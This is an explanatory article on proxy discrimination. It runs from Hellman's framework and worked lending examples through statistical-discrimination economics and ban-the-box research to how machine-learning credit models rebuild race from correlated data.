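# When AI Systems Act on Demographic Proxies for What They Are Trying to Predict

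## What it means to act on a proxy

Many decisions depend on a fact that the person deciding cannot observe. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, and an army wants to know whether a man its drones are following is a fighter. Each may instead act on something it can observe, such as an address or a pattern of phone calls, because it tends to go along with the unknown fact. A trait used this way is a proxy. People relied on proxies long before computers, but machine learning has made the practice routine, since training a model to predict an outcome largely means finding whatever in the data correlates with that outcome. Sometimes the correlate is a person's race or sex, or a trait closely tied to race or sex. A decision-maker who relies on it may make fewer mistakes but still wrong some of the people judged by it.

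### One applicant and one lender

Ruth asks a bank for a $10,000 loan to open a shop. The bank wants to know whether she will repay it, but nobody can know that yet. The bank does know her zip code. Her neighbourhood, Southside, is mostly Black, and its borrowers have repaid less often than those elsewhere in the city.

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) uses three letters to describe such a case. T, the target, is what the decision-maker wants to know, here repayment. S is a suspect or protected trait, such as race or sex, whose use law or morality restricts. P is a trait that may be a proxy for S, here the zip code. In everyday usage, a proxy can also stand in for T, as when race stands in for repayment. A trait can therefore replace something unobserved (T) or something forbidden (S), and Ruth's zip code may do both. Scholars and courts disagree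 about whether P is a proxy for S because of a statistical link, a history of injustice or somebody's intention.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 from Northside and 400 from Southside, and the bank lends to everyone from Northside and no one from Southside.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside: bank lends | 540 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 600 |
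| Southside: bank refuses | 260 (false negatives) | 140 (true negatives) | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the target property, here 800 in 1,000, or 80%. A false positive is someone the bank selects who lacks the property, and a false negative is someone who has it but whom the bank misses. Precision is the share of those selected who have the property, here 540 of 600, or 90%. Because a "positive" decision in lending is a benefit, the 260 false negatives have the strongest complaint, whereas the false positives would have it if the decision were a punishment or a missile strike.

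Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Writing Pr for probability,

Pr(T | P) = Pr(P | T) × Pr(T) / Pr(P).

The chance that someone with trait P has the target property equals the share of people with the property who have P, times the base rate, divided by the share of everyone who has P. For Southside, that is 0.325 × 0.80 / 0.40 = 0.65. The two conditional probabilities are easy to confuse. About a third of the people who would repay live in Southside, but about two thirds of the applicants from Southside would repay.

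The base rate matters more than people tend to expect, and a clue that works well when the target is common can be wrong most of the time when the target is rare. If only 10% of the population would repay, but 67.5% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones still lived in Northside, as in the table, precision among Northside applicants would fall from 90% to 20%.

### When to act, and whose costs count

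A probability does not settle what to do. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that an applicant will repay, given everything the bank knows about her. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (a loan that goes bad) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a good borrower turned away). If the bank lends, it errs only when she defaults, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it refuses, it errs only when she would have repaid, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Lending is the cheaper bet when

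(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a default costs the bank $6,000 after recoveries, and turning away a good borrower costs it $2,000 in lost interest. The threshold for lending is then a repayment probability of 6,000 / 8,000, or 0.75. Northside applicants are above it at 0.90, while Ruth is below it at 0.65. Across all 1,000 applicants, the bank's errors cost it $880,000 under the zip-code rule and would cost $1.2 million if it lent to everyone. Relying on a correlate can be rational in the sense that the bank's beliefs match the frequencies and acting on them saves it $320,000.

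Those sums include only the bank's money. If the bank refuses Ruth when she would have repaid, she has to borrow on worse terms or give up the shop. If her loss is $4,000, adding it to the bank's raises C_FN to $6,000 and lowers the threshold to 0.50, so the bank should lend to her. Across all applicants, 260 borrowers who would have repaid lose a total of $1.04 million so that the bank can save $320,000.

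Counting applicants' interests does not always help applicants, though. Default hurts borrowers too, through lost collateral and ruined credit. If that harm also comes to $6,000, then C_FP is $12,000, the threshold rises to about 0.67, and Ruth again falls just below it. These calculations use the same facts about Ruth and Southside and differ only in whose losses they count. The formula can't determine whose losses should count.

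### Three complaints that run together

People who object to the bank's treatment of Ruth may mean quite different things.

They may mean that the correlation is false. Perhaps Southside borrowers repay as often as anyone else, and the bank believes otherwise out of prejudice or because its records come from one bad year. Better data would correct the error, and a bank that wants to make money has its own reason to collect it.

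Or they may mean that the correlation is real but the bank relies on it too heavily. Suppose the bank could also look at rent payments, and that 208 of the 260 good borrowers in Southside have a clean rent record, as do 42 of the 140 who would default. Of the 250 Southside applicants with a clean record, 83% would repay, which is above the bank's threshold. If Ruth is one of them, refusing her because of her zip code is a mistake even by the bank's self-interested standard. Lending to those 250 would cut the cost of its errors from $880,000 to $716,000.

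Suppose that after a bank has considered everything else it can find out about an applicant, race still moves its estimate from one side of the threshold to the other. The hard complaint is that the bank should not act on this correlation, even though it is real and the bank has given it the right weight. Better statistics cannot resolve that complaint. Hellman points out that race is statistically relevant to whether a person will repay, although courts sometimes explain the ban on using it by calling it irrelevant. Protected traits help to predict many outcomes that lenders and employers reasonably care about, and law and morality restrict their use whether or not that use is rational.

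US credit regulation follows this pattern. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to consider age, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant. The system may not use any other protected trait, even if doing so would make the score more accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* makes a similar point about rationality with a case that doesn't involve prediction. A restaurant owner realises that hiring staff of a certain race would drive away racist customers. Race is now relevant to the owner's profits, but refusing to hire people because of their race still seems discriminatory.

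### Why accurate reliance might be wrong

One reply is that the hard complaint is really a dispute about whose costs count. On a harm-based view, discrimination is wrong because of what it does to people's lives, and some versions add that the harm accumulates as many lenders each contribute a little to keeping a disadvantaged group disadvantaged. If C_FN should include all of this harm, the threshold falls, and the bank's policy looks rational only because the bank left out most of the costs.

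In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main counterexample to the harm view, an employer fires a woman out of sexism, but she never learns the motive and soon finds a better-paid job. The firing still seems wrong, even though she ends up no worse off. Defenders of the harm view can reply that the employer merely showed a bad character, but this gives up the judgement that the firing was wrong. They can also reply that losing the job was itself a harm whatever came next, but this comes close to making every act of discrimination wrong by definition.

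Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, places the wrong in the decision-maker's deliberation, which fails to give a person's interests the same weight as other people's. This explains the sexist employer well, but it fits Ruth's bank less well. If the bank ignores every applicant's interests alike and uses race only as evidence about repayment, it has not obviously given Ruth's interests less weight than anyone else's.

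Hellman's own view does apply to the accurate bank. She argues that protected traits are special because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. An act's meaning depends on its social context, so it can demean people even when the intentions and statistics behind it are good. Eidelson objects that social meaning may carry no moral weight of its own. A tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means, and hurts no one, has broken a convention, but it is unclear whether the tourist has done wrong.

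### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law sorts these cases into two categories. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. If a bank gave Ruth a lower mark because she is Black, that would be disparate treatment even if the mark were accurate, and the bank would face a heavy burden of justification.

Disparate impact concerns a rule that does not mention the protected trait but falls harder on one group. The plaintiff does not have to prove a bad motive, and the defendant can answer that the rule serves a legitimate business need. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court described the housing department's version of the test. The plaintiff first shows that a practice causes a disparity. The defendant then has to prove that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest. Even if the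 defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory effect.

To apply that test to Ruth's bank, suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants are Black, 300 of them in Southside, and the other 600 are white. The zip-code rule turns away 75% of Black applicants and 17% of white ones. The bank replies that repayment rates are 90% in Northside and 65% in Southside. Ruth's lawyers respond that using the rent records would save the bank money and reduce refusals in Southside from 400 to 150. On these facts she should win. The test works well against overuse of a correlation, but it does much less about a neutral trait that the bank has weighted correctly and cannot replace, because the business defence then succeeds.

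In consumer credit, federal regulators have abandoned the effects test. The CFPB's rule, published in April 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 statute against discrimination in lending, does not provide for it. Under the rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of helping or hurting people with a protected trait. The Bureau's main argument is that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits and, unlike the employment and housing statutes, does not mention effects. It also worries that lenders afraid of liability would start considering race in order to avoid disparities. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Opponents could cite a 1976 Senate report telling courts and agencies they were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices,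 and many argued that the spread of AI in lending makes such scrutiny more necessary.

*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such suit.

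On the Bureau's reading, Ruth has no claim under the Act unless someone at the bank chose the zip code in order to sort applicants by race. Whether the bank has wronged her is a separate question. Hellman suggests that calling her zip code a proxy for race, in the sense worth arguing about, means claiming that the bank's use of it should face the same scrutiny as the use of race itself. Defending that claim requires explaining why a lender should not use race even when its statistics are accurate. An insurer that prices by sex and an army that fires on a pattern of behaviour raise the same question of when it is rational but wrongful to rely on a group-level correlation.

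## An employer with an imperfect test

In the 1970s economists studied a problem like the bank's, with an employer in place of the lender. The employer in these models wants only to make money and doesn't dislike any group. It wants productive workers but can't observe productivity before hiring, so it gives applicants an imperfect test. It also knows each applicant's demographic group. Economists call it statistical discrimination when the employer judges applicants partly by their group's average because it knows too little about them as individuals.

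### Pulling a score towards the group average

Edmund Phelps published the basic model in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). Let q be an applicant's true productivity and y the test score. Then

y = q + noise,

where the noise is luck, nerves and anything else that moves the score without affecting productivity. The test's reliability, β, is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences in productivity:

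β = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(noise)).

A perfect test has a β of 1 and a useless one has a β of 0. If productivity and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

estimate of q = (1 − β)μ_g + βy,

where μ_g is the mean productivity of the applicant's group. An unusually high score probably owes something to good luck, so the employer pulls it back towards the group's average, and pulls harder if the test is noisy. A model trained to minimise its prediction errors learns to make much the same inference without anyone writing the formula into it.

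Suppose group A has a mean productivity of 100, group B has a mean of 90, and β is 0.6. Alan, from group A, and Brian, from group B, both score 110. The employer's estimate is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 110 = 106 for Alan and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 110 = 102 for Brian. Brian would have needed a score of almost 117 to get the same estimate as Alan. With a better test, where β is 0.9, the estimates are 109 and 108. The gap between the estimates for two people from different groups with the same score is (1 − β) times the difference in group means, which is 4 points when β is 0.6 and 1 point when β is 0.9.

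Better information about each individual therefore makes group membership matter less. Adding a second test of the same quality and averaging the two scores raises β from 0.6 to 0.75 and cuts the gap to 2.5 points. But the employer, like Ruth's bank, counts only its own costs when deciding whether to pay for a second test.

An employer can be right on average about people with a given score and still treat equally productive people unequally. Members of group B who score 110 really do have an average productivity of 102. But if two people, one from each group, both have a true productivity of 110, their scores will average 110 over many tests, and the employer's estimates will average 102 for the member of group B and 106 for the other. The employer underrates both, but it underrates the member of group B by twice as much.

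### When the test works better for one group

An employer may estimate productivity differently for two people with the same test score even if their groups are equally productive on average. Suppose both groups have a mean of 100, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B, perhaps because its designers tried it out mainly on group A. From a score of 110, the employer would estimate 109 for a member of group A and 106 for a member of group B. From a score of 90, it would estimate 91 and 94. Because the employer gives less weight to group B's scores, strong candidates from that group lose and weak ones gain.

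Aigner and Cain pointed out that these gains and losses cancel. If employers pay each worker a wage equal to their estimated productivity, the two groups earn the same on average, so the model doesn't explain why one group earns less. They therefore added the assumption that employers are averse to risk. After seeing a score, an employer remains less certain about a member of group B, so it may pay that worker less or hire someone else.

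A selective employer can hire two equally productive groups at different rates even if it is not averse to risk. Suppose true productivity has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the employer hires only people whose estimated productivity is at least 110. About 15% of group A reaches that threshold but only about 10% of group B, because the less reliable test keeps more of group B's estimates close to the mean of 100. This happens even though the employer applies the same standard to its best estimate of each person. If the threshold were 90, a larger share of group B than of group A would be hired.

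### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the difference in means as given. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn contrast models like his, in which groups differ for an outside reason such as past discrimination, with models in which groups start out identical and become different because of what people believe about each other. In *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), Kenneth Arrow described how that could happen. If employers expect few members of a group to have a skill, they reward its members less for acquiring it, so fewer acquire it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed a precise version of this argument in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993).

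Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A skilled job is worth $10,000 more to a worker than the alternative. Anyone can train for it, but the cost varies by worker, spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 in both groups. The employer gains $5,000 from each trained worker it puts in the job and loses $5,000 on each untrained one, so it hires anyone who is more likely than not to be trained. It can't observe training directly, so it uses a test. Among trained workers, 30% clearly pass and 70% get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 60% clearly fail and 40% get an unclear result.

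Everything turns on what the employer does with the unclear results, and that depends on how many people it thinks have trained.

| Per 100 workers in the group | Employers expect 60 to be trained | Employers expect 30 to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, unclear result | 42 | 21 |
| Untrained, unclear result | 16 | 28 |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is trained | 72% | 43% |
| What employers do with unclear results | Hire | Reject |
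| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of the job without training | 40% | 0% |
| What training is worth to a worker | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Workers who train | 60 | 30 |

Both beliefs turn out to be correct. If employers hold the optimistic belief about group A and the pessimistic one about group B, their records will show that members of group B are half as likely to be trained, although the two groups began with the same abilities and took the same test. The employers' initial guess about a group's training rate need not be accurate, because any guess below about 36% leads them to reject unclear results, and the rate then settles at 30%.

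If a single employer started hiring group B applicants with unclear test results, it would gain 21 trained workers and 28 untrained ones per 100 applicants, and lose $35,000. Its change would do little to raise the number who train, because workers decide whether to train by looking at the whole job market. If all employers changed together, the training rate would rise to 60%, and their combined profit per 100 applicants from group B would rise from $45,000 to $220,000. The workers would also be better off. Each employer responds rationally to group B's current training rate, but that rate results from all the employers' rejections combined.

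Coate and Loury asked whether affirmative action could break the pattern. In the example, a law that made employers hire people from group B with unclear results would break it, because training would then be worth $6,000. A law that requires equal hiring rates may not. Employers hire 76% of group A, and if group B is a small minority, the cheapest way to match that rate is to hire some of its members who clearly failed. That makes training less necessary. The process can settle with 40% of group B trained and employers hiring a third of its clear failures, which Coate and Loury called a patronising equilibrium. With these numbers, lifting the quota at that point would close the remaining gap, because 40% is high enough for employers to keep hiring people with unclear results by choice. Other assumptions give worse outcomes, and Coate and Loury concluded that a quota could either end a stereotype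 or preserve it.

Patty and Penn apply this literature to algorithms. Researchers who measure an algorithm's fairness usually treat the trait it predicts as fixed and ask whether its errors fall equally on different groups. But people may decide whether to acquire skills based on how they expect the algorithm to treat them. A hiring model could predict training in group B accurately and still be part of the reason so few people in that group train.

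### Prejudice and mistaken beliefs

In Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the employer dislikes hiring members of a group and will give up some profit to avoid it. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. If the two groups have equal means of 100 and the test has a reliability of 0.6 for both, an employer with this taste estimates that Alan and Brian are both worth 106 but treats Brian as if he were worth 102. It therefore makes the same decisions about the two men as the employer who dislikes nobody but knows that group B has a lower mean.

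Raising the test's reliability to 0.9 reduces the statistical gap from 4 points to 1, but the prejudiced employer still subtracts 4. Competition should also discourage prejudice more than statistical discrimination, because rivals can profit by hiring the good workers a prejudiced employer turns away. An employer whose group averages are accurate gives rivals no such opportunity unless one of them finds a cheaper or better test.

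This two-way division leaves out employers whose beliefs about a group are wrong. Suppose the true mean of group B is 90, but the employer believes it is 80. With a test reliability of 0.6, the employer predicts 98 for Brian, although members of group B with his score average 102. The employer will pass over workers who would have made it money, as a prejudiced employer does. A researcher who assumes that employers' beliefs are accurate will attribute the lost profit to dislike.

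In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) showed that this confusion is a general problem. Mistaken beliefs can produce behaviour that looks like prejudice, accurate statistical discrimination or a mixture of the two. They reviewed economists' empirical work on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers considered inaccurate beliefs, although most tried to distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination. The omission matters because correct information about group B could change the mistaken employer's decisions but would not change the prejudiced employer's dislike.

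The mistaken employer may not learn from experience, because it observes the productivity only of the people it hires. If it never hires from group B, it never gets evidence against its belief, and if it hires a few who do well, it can treat them as exceptions. Learning about the theory of statistical discrimination may even make matters worse. András Tilcsik found in *Statistical Discrimination and the Rationalization of Stereotypes* (2020) that managers who had encountered the theory were more likely to think stereotypes accurate and to discriminate by gender in hiring. Telling them about criticisms of the theory reduced the effect.

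### Removing a question from the application form

"Ban the box" laws let economists see what real employers do when they lose a piece of information about individual applicants. The box is the question on a job application about criminal convictions. The laws make employers wait to ask it, until after the first interview in New Jersey and until after a conditional offer in New York City. Supporters hoped that the laws would help people with records and, because Black men are more likely to have a record, reduce racial gaps in employment. But under the Phelps model, an employer who can't see the record has less reliable information about each applicant and so has more reason to rely on race.

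In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in both places, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. The jobs were entry-level, mostly in chain restaurants and shops. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly gave half of the men a conviction for a minor drug or property felony. They counted how often employers called or emailed back.

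Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back a man who had none. At companies that removed the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, gives the gap as 0.8 percentage points before the change, which is small enough to be chance, and 4.4 points after it. The callback rate for Black applicants was 10.7% before and 10.4% after.

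A breakdown that Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, presented shows who gained and who lost.

| Callback rate | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before, with a conviction | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Before, without a conviction | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| After, employer can't tell | 10.3% | 14.8% |

Black men without a record lost about 3 points, while white men with a record gained about 6.

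Callbacks might have shifted between the two periods for other reasons, such as the season. To account for this, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), an earlier draft of the study, uses stores that did not have the box as a comparison. Before the laws, only about 37% of the applications sent had it. At stores that dropped the question, the white advantage in callbacks grew by 3.2 points. Over the same months it shrank by 0.5 points at the comparison stores, which leaves 3.7 points to attribute to the law. The estimate is not very precise, and most versions of it only just pass the usual test of statistical significance.

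The pattern fits statistical discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs about conviction rates. If employers without the box averaged their old callback rates for applicants with and without convictions, weighted by the share they assumed had one, the Black callback rate of 10.3% would imply that they assumed about 57% of Black applicants had a conviction. The white rate ended up above the old rate for men with clean records, which would imply that they assumed no white applicants had one. This calculation is rough, but both results are far from the real figures. In national survey data that Agan and Starr analysed, 29% of Black men and 25% of white men aged 18 to 25 without a degree had a conviction.

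Employers also overlooked a better clue to who had a record. The researchers had randomly given some applicants a high-school diploma and others a GED, an equivalency certificate that many people earn in prison. In the same survey, 43% of young men with a GED and no degree had a conviction by 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. Yet GED holders got about as many callbacks as diploma holders, whether or not the application had the box. Agan and Starr concluded that employers were relying on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates.

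They could not rule out that ordinary prejudice contributed to the result. Some employers may turn down a borderline candidate for being Black or for having a record, and either reason is enough. Hiding records would help white men with records at those employers but would not help Black men, whatever the employers believed about crime.

### From callbacks to jobs

Studies that use invented applicants can measure callbacks but not hiring. In *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) looked at employment between 2004 and 2014, comparing places that adopted ban-the-box policies at different times. They found that the policies lowered the employment rate of Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. Older Black men without a degree, who are less likely to have recently left prison, became more likely to have a job. Doleac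 and Hansen took this as a sign that employers were guessing at recent convictions rather than acting on a dislike of Black workers in general.

That result has not held up well. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser 2025) corrected errors in the record of which places had which laws. The estimate stayed about the same in the survey that Doleac and Hansen mainly used, but a much larger survey showed no detectable effect. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang 2024) extended the period to 2019. For young Black men without a degree, it found a fall in employment of three to four percentage points up to 2014, a rise of two points after that, and no statistically significant effect over the whole period. Falling unemployment may explain the change, since it left employers less able to be selective. But Kaestner and Wang also traced the earlier drop to laws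 that covered only state government jobs, and there are too few of those jobs to explain a fall of that size. Laws covering private employers, the kind that Agan and Starr studied, were rare before 2014.

Other researchers asked whether the laws helped people with criminal records. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs*, linked court and earnings records for about 300,000 people in Washington State and found that Seattle's 2013 law made almost no difference to the employment of people with convictions. Employers may have run the background check later, or people with records may already have been applying to firms willing to hire them. Public employers seem to have behaved differently. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* reported that Terry-Ann Craigie's research on government jobs found better prospects for people with records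 and no sign of racial stereotyping.

The callback experiment is good evidence of how chain stores in two places first responded to applications, but the evidence that the laws reduced Black men's employment across the country is now weak. The two findings are compatible because Agan and Starr gave half of their applicants a record, and most of the stores they applied to had never asked about records on the form. Rose notes that average callback rates across all the employers in the experiment rose slightly for both Black and white applicants.

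Research on other kinds of information mostly agrees with the Phelps model. Doleac and Hansen cite work by Abigail Wozniak which found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains among low-skilled Black men. Many people had expected the tests to hurt them. Employers had apparently been using race to guess at drug use, and a negative test let an applicant prove them wrong. Taking information away had the opposite effect when employers were banned from checking credit histories. The bans lowered Black applicants' job-finding rate by 7% to 16%, according to EconoFact, which summarises economic research for general readers.

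It doesn't follow that employers should see applicants' criminal records. The legal scholar Noah Zatz, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III*, argues that the harm comes from employers' racial stereotyping and that the law shouldn't be blamed for it. Such stereotyping is illegal disparate treatment even when it is accurate, though regulators find it hard to prove why an employer didn't call someone back. Giving employers the records also harms Black men with convictions, who lose the callbacks that the ban had given them. J-PAL mentions that employers could also hide applicants' names from themselves. That would remove the most obvious clue to race, though an address or the name of a high school might still reveal it.

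## A lending model that is never told the borrower's race

To comply with the ban on scoring borrowers by race, banks usually leave race out of the data they use to train a lending model. The model may still treat many borrowers as it would have if the data had included race, even if nobody at the bank wants that. An employer that hides applicants' names from itself has the same problem.

### What training rewards

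Ruth's bank picked her zip code by hand. Suppose a bank instead has records of n past borrowers and lets a computer work out which facts about them matter. For borrower i, write xᵢ for the facts the model receives and yᵢ for what happened, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A model f turns xᵢ into a predicted chance of default. The standard way to train it is empirical risk minimisation, which means searching for the f that makes the average error on the records as small as possible:

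average error = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

"Empirical risk" is a name for this average and has nothing to do with the risk of default.

Take all the borrowers who have the same x, and suppose that a share m of them defaulted. If the model predicts q for each of them, its average error on these borrowers is

m(1 − m) + (q − m)².

The first part is unavoidable, because nothing in the data separates the defaulters from the others. The second part disappears when q equals m, so the best prediction for people who look alike in the data is the share of them who defaulted. A feature is useful if splitting people by it produces groups with different default rates.

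The formula does not include the reason the rates differ. A feature may cause default, share a cause with it, or only indicate that a borrower belongs to a group that defaults more often. In each case, using the feature lowers the average error. Engineers' precautions against fitting flukes in the training data do not remove correlations that also hold in new data.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses a spam filter to explain how a computer learns from labelled examples. People label emails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds the phrases and sender addresses that go along with each label, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The study also describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own past admission decisions as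 the examples. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so. Since it was built to predict the staff's decisions, reproducing their prejudice made it more accurate. A bank that trains its model on loan officers' past approvals takes the same risk. Training on repayment avoids that problem, but the model can still use a stand-in for race.

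### Where the postcode gets its weight

Suppose that a borrower's true chance of default is

0.05 + 0.05P + 0.10S.

P is 1 for people in one of a city's two postcodes and 0 for people in the other. S is 1 for members of a racial group that the law protects. The 0.10 does not mean that race makes people default. It covers everything the bank hasn't measured that differs between the groups, such as savings or relatives who could help with a payment. Half of the borrowers live in each postcode, and the group makes up 80% of borrowers where P = 1 and 20% where P = 0. For 1,000 borrowers, that gives:

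| | Borrowers | Chance of default | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0, outside the group | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| P = 0, in the group | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| P = 1, outside the group | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| P = 1, in the group | 400 | 20% | 80 |

With both facts in the data, training would recover the formula. Without S, the model can only predict the average for each postcode, which is 35 defaults in 500 (0.07) where P = 0 and 90 in 500 (0.18) where P = 1. The gap is 0.11, although living in the second postcode adds only 0.05 to anyone's risk. The rest comes from the difference in who lives there:

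0.05 + 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11.

So 0.05 of the gap is the postcode's own effect, and 0.06 is the postcode standing in for the group.

A model could give the postcode only its own weight by predicting 0.10 and 0.15, but its average error would be 0.0009 higher, so ordinary training moves the model away from those predictions. Some training methods deliberately allow this higher error. The lending model gives the postcode exactly the weight that makes its predictions most accurate, whereas some models rely on a correlate more than the data justify.

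Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%. If it used S, it would refuse everyone in the group and no one outside it. Without S, it refuses everyone in the second postcode, which means 80% of the group and 20% of the other borrowers. Deleting race helps the 100 group members who live in the first postcode and hurts the 100 people outside the group who live in the second, because the bank now treats their risk as 18% when it is really 10%. The decision is the same for the other 800 borrowers.

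### Deleting the postcode as well

The bank might remove the postcode too. Suppose its data also include where people shop, and that 70% of the group and 30% of everyone else use a certain supermarket. Shopping there has no effect on anyone's ability to repay. But the supermarket's customers are mostly from the group, so 15.1% of them default, compared with 9.9% of other borrowers. The model will therefore use whether someone shops there, and if the bank deletes that, the model will use whatever correlates next best.

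Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the other data still contain the information that the deleted trait carried. Each clue may be weak, but a model can combine many of them. If 21 clues were each as informative as the supermarket, and were independent of one another within each group, the group that most of them pointed to would be the right one for 97% of borrowers. With five clues, the figure would be 84%. Real clues overlap, so a model would need more of them to be as accurate, but lenders can buy data on thousands of traits. The more accurately the combined clues identify race, the closer the bank's decisions come to those it would have made with race in the data.

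Ordinary facts can combine to reveal a protected trait. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of a lender that doesn't know whether applicants are divorced, even though a change of surname and the number of joint accounts reveal it. Marital status is a protected trait in US credit law. According to the article, the lender may lawfully use both facts unless it intends to exclude divorced people.

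Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that banning the obvious proxies for race achieves little, because AI systems then use less intuitive ones. Those may even predict race better. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* cites legal scholarship showing that online purchases or location data can correlate more closely with race than zip code or income. A regulator who checks a list of inputs for suspicious names could miss them.

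### Adding data instead of removing it

Prince and Schwarcz think that whether an AI system will find proxies for a protected trait depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. A gene that causes cancer predicts insurance claims, and no ordinary fact about a person's life can replace the information in it. They call such a trait directly predictive, and consider it virtually inevitable that an AI system denied the trait will find proxies for it. A trait is indirectly predictive if it matters only because it is correlated with something else that a firm could measure. Better data can then make the trait unnecessary.

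The postcode example shows the difference. Suppose race predicted default only because 70% of the group but 20% of other borrowers have almost no savings, and that having none adds 20 percentage points to the risk. Writing L = 1 for people without savings, the chance of default is

0.01 + 0.05P + 0.20L.

This gives both groups the same average risks as before. But if the bank records savings, training reduces the postcode's weight from 0.11 to 0.05. The postcode no longer stands in for race, because race doesn't improve the prediction once the model has savings.

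With the 12% cut-off, the bank now refuses people without savings, who make up 70% of the group and 20% of the others. The group does better than under the postcode model, which refused 80% of them. But removing a stand-in for race can also increase a racial disparity. If the bank sets interest rates by predicted risk instead of refusing people, the average gap in predicted risk between the groups grows from 6.6 to 13 percentage points.

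### What mortgage data show

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on US mortgages to predict default with both a traditional statistical model and machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated market, the switch widened the differences in interest rates between and within groups.

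They then tested two explanations for the change. The newer model might have been reconstructing race from the other data, which they call triangulation, or fitting more complicated relationships between default and the permitted variables, which they call flexibility. For example, if risk rises steeply at very low incomes, a model that can only fit straight lines will underestimate the risk of people with those incomes. A more flexible model corrects the error, which disadvantages a group with more very-low-income people. Flexibility explained most of the change, which counts against the idea that better models hurt minority borrowers mainly by detecting their race. But the study used conventional mortgage data, and a lender with shopping and location records would have far more information from which to reconstruct race.

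*How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) finds a different problem, which is that credit scores are less reliable for historically under-served groups. This is mostly because their credit files contain less information, not because the scoring models leave out protected traits. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. The problem is the same as that of the employer whose test works less well for one group, and adding race to the model would do little to fix it.

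The target in both studies was default, but a lender can also train a model to predict how high a price a customer will accept. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages on which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed buyers of home loans, carry the risk of default. Lenders therefore have no reason to cover that risk by charging different rates to two borrowers with the same official risk rating. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more, and across these loans and government-insured ones the difference cost them over $450 million a year. On the loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, online lenders that relied on algorithms had disparities similar to those of other lenders. One plausible explanation is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. If so, a model trained to maximise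 profit could find traits that identify these people and, like a model trained to predict default, use them regardless of why they work.

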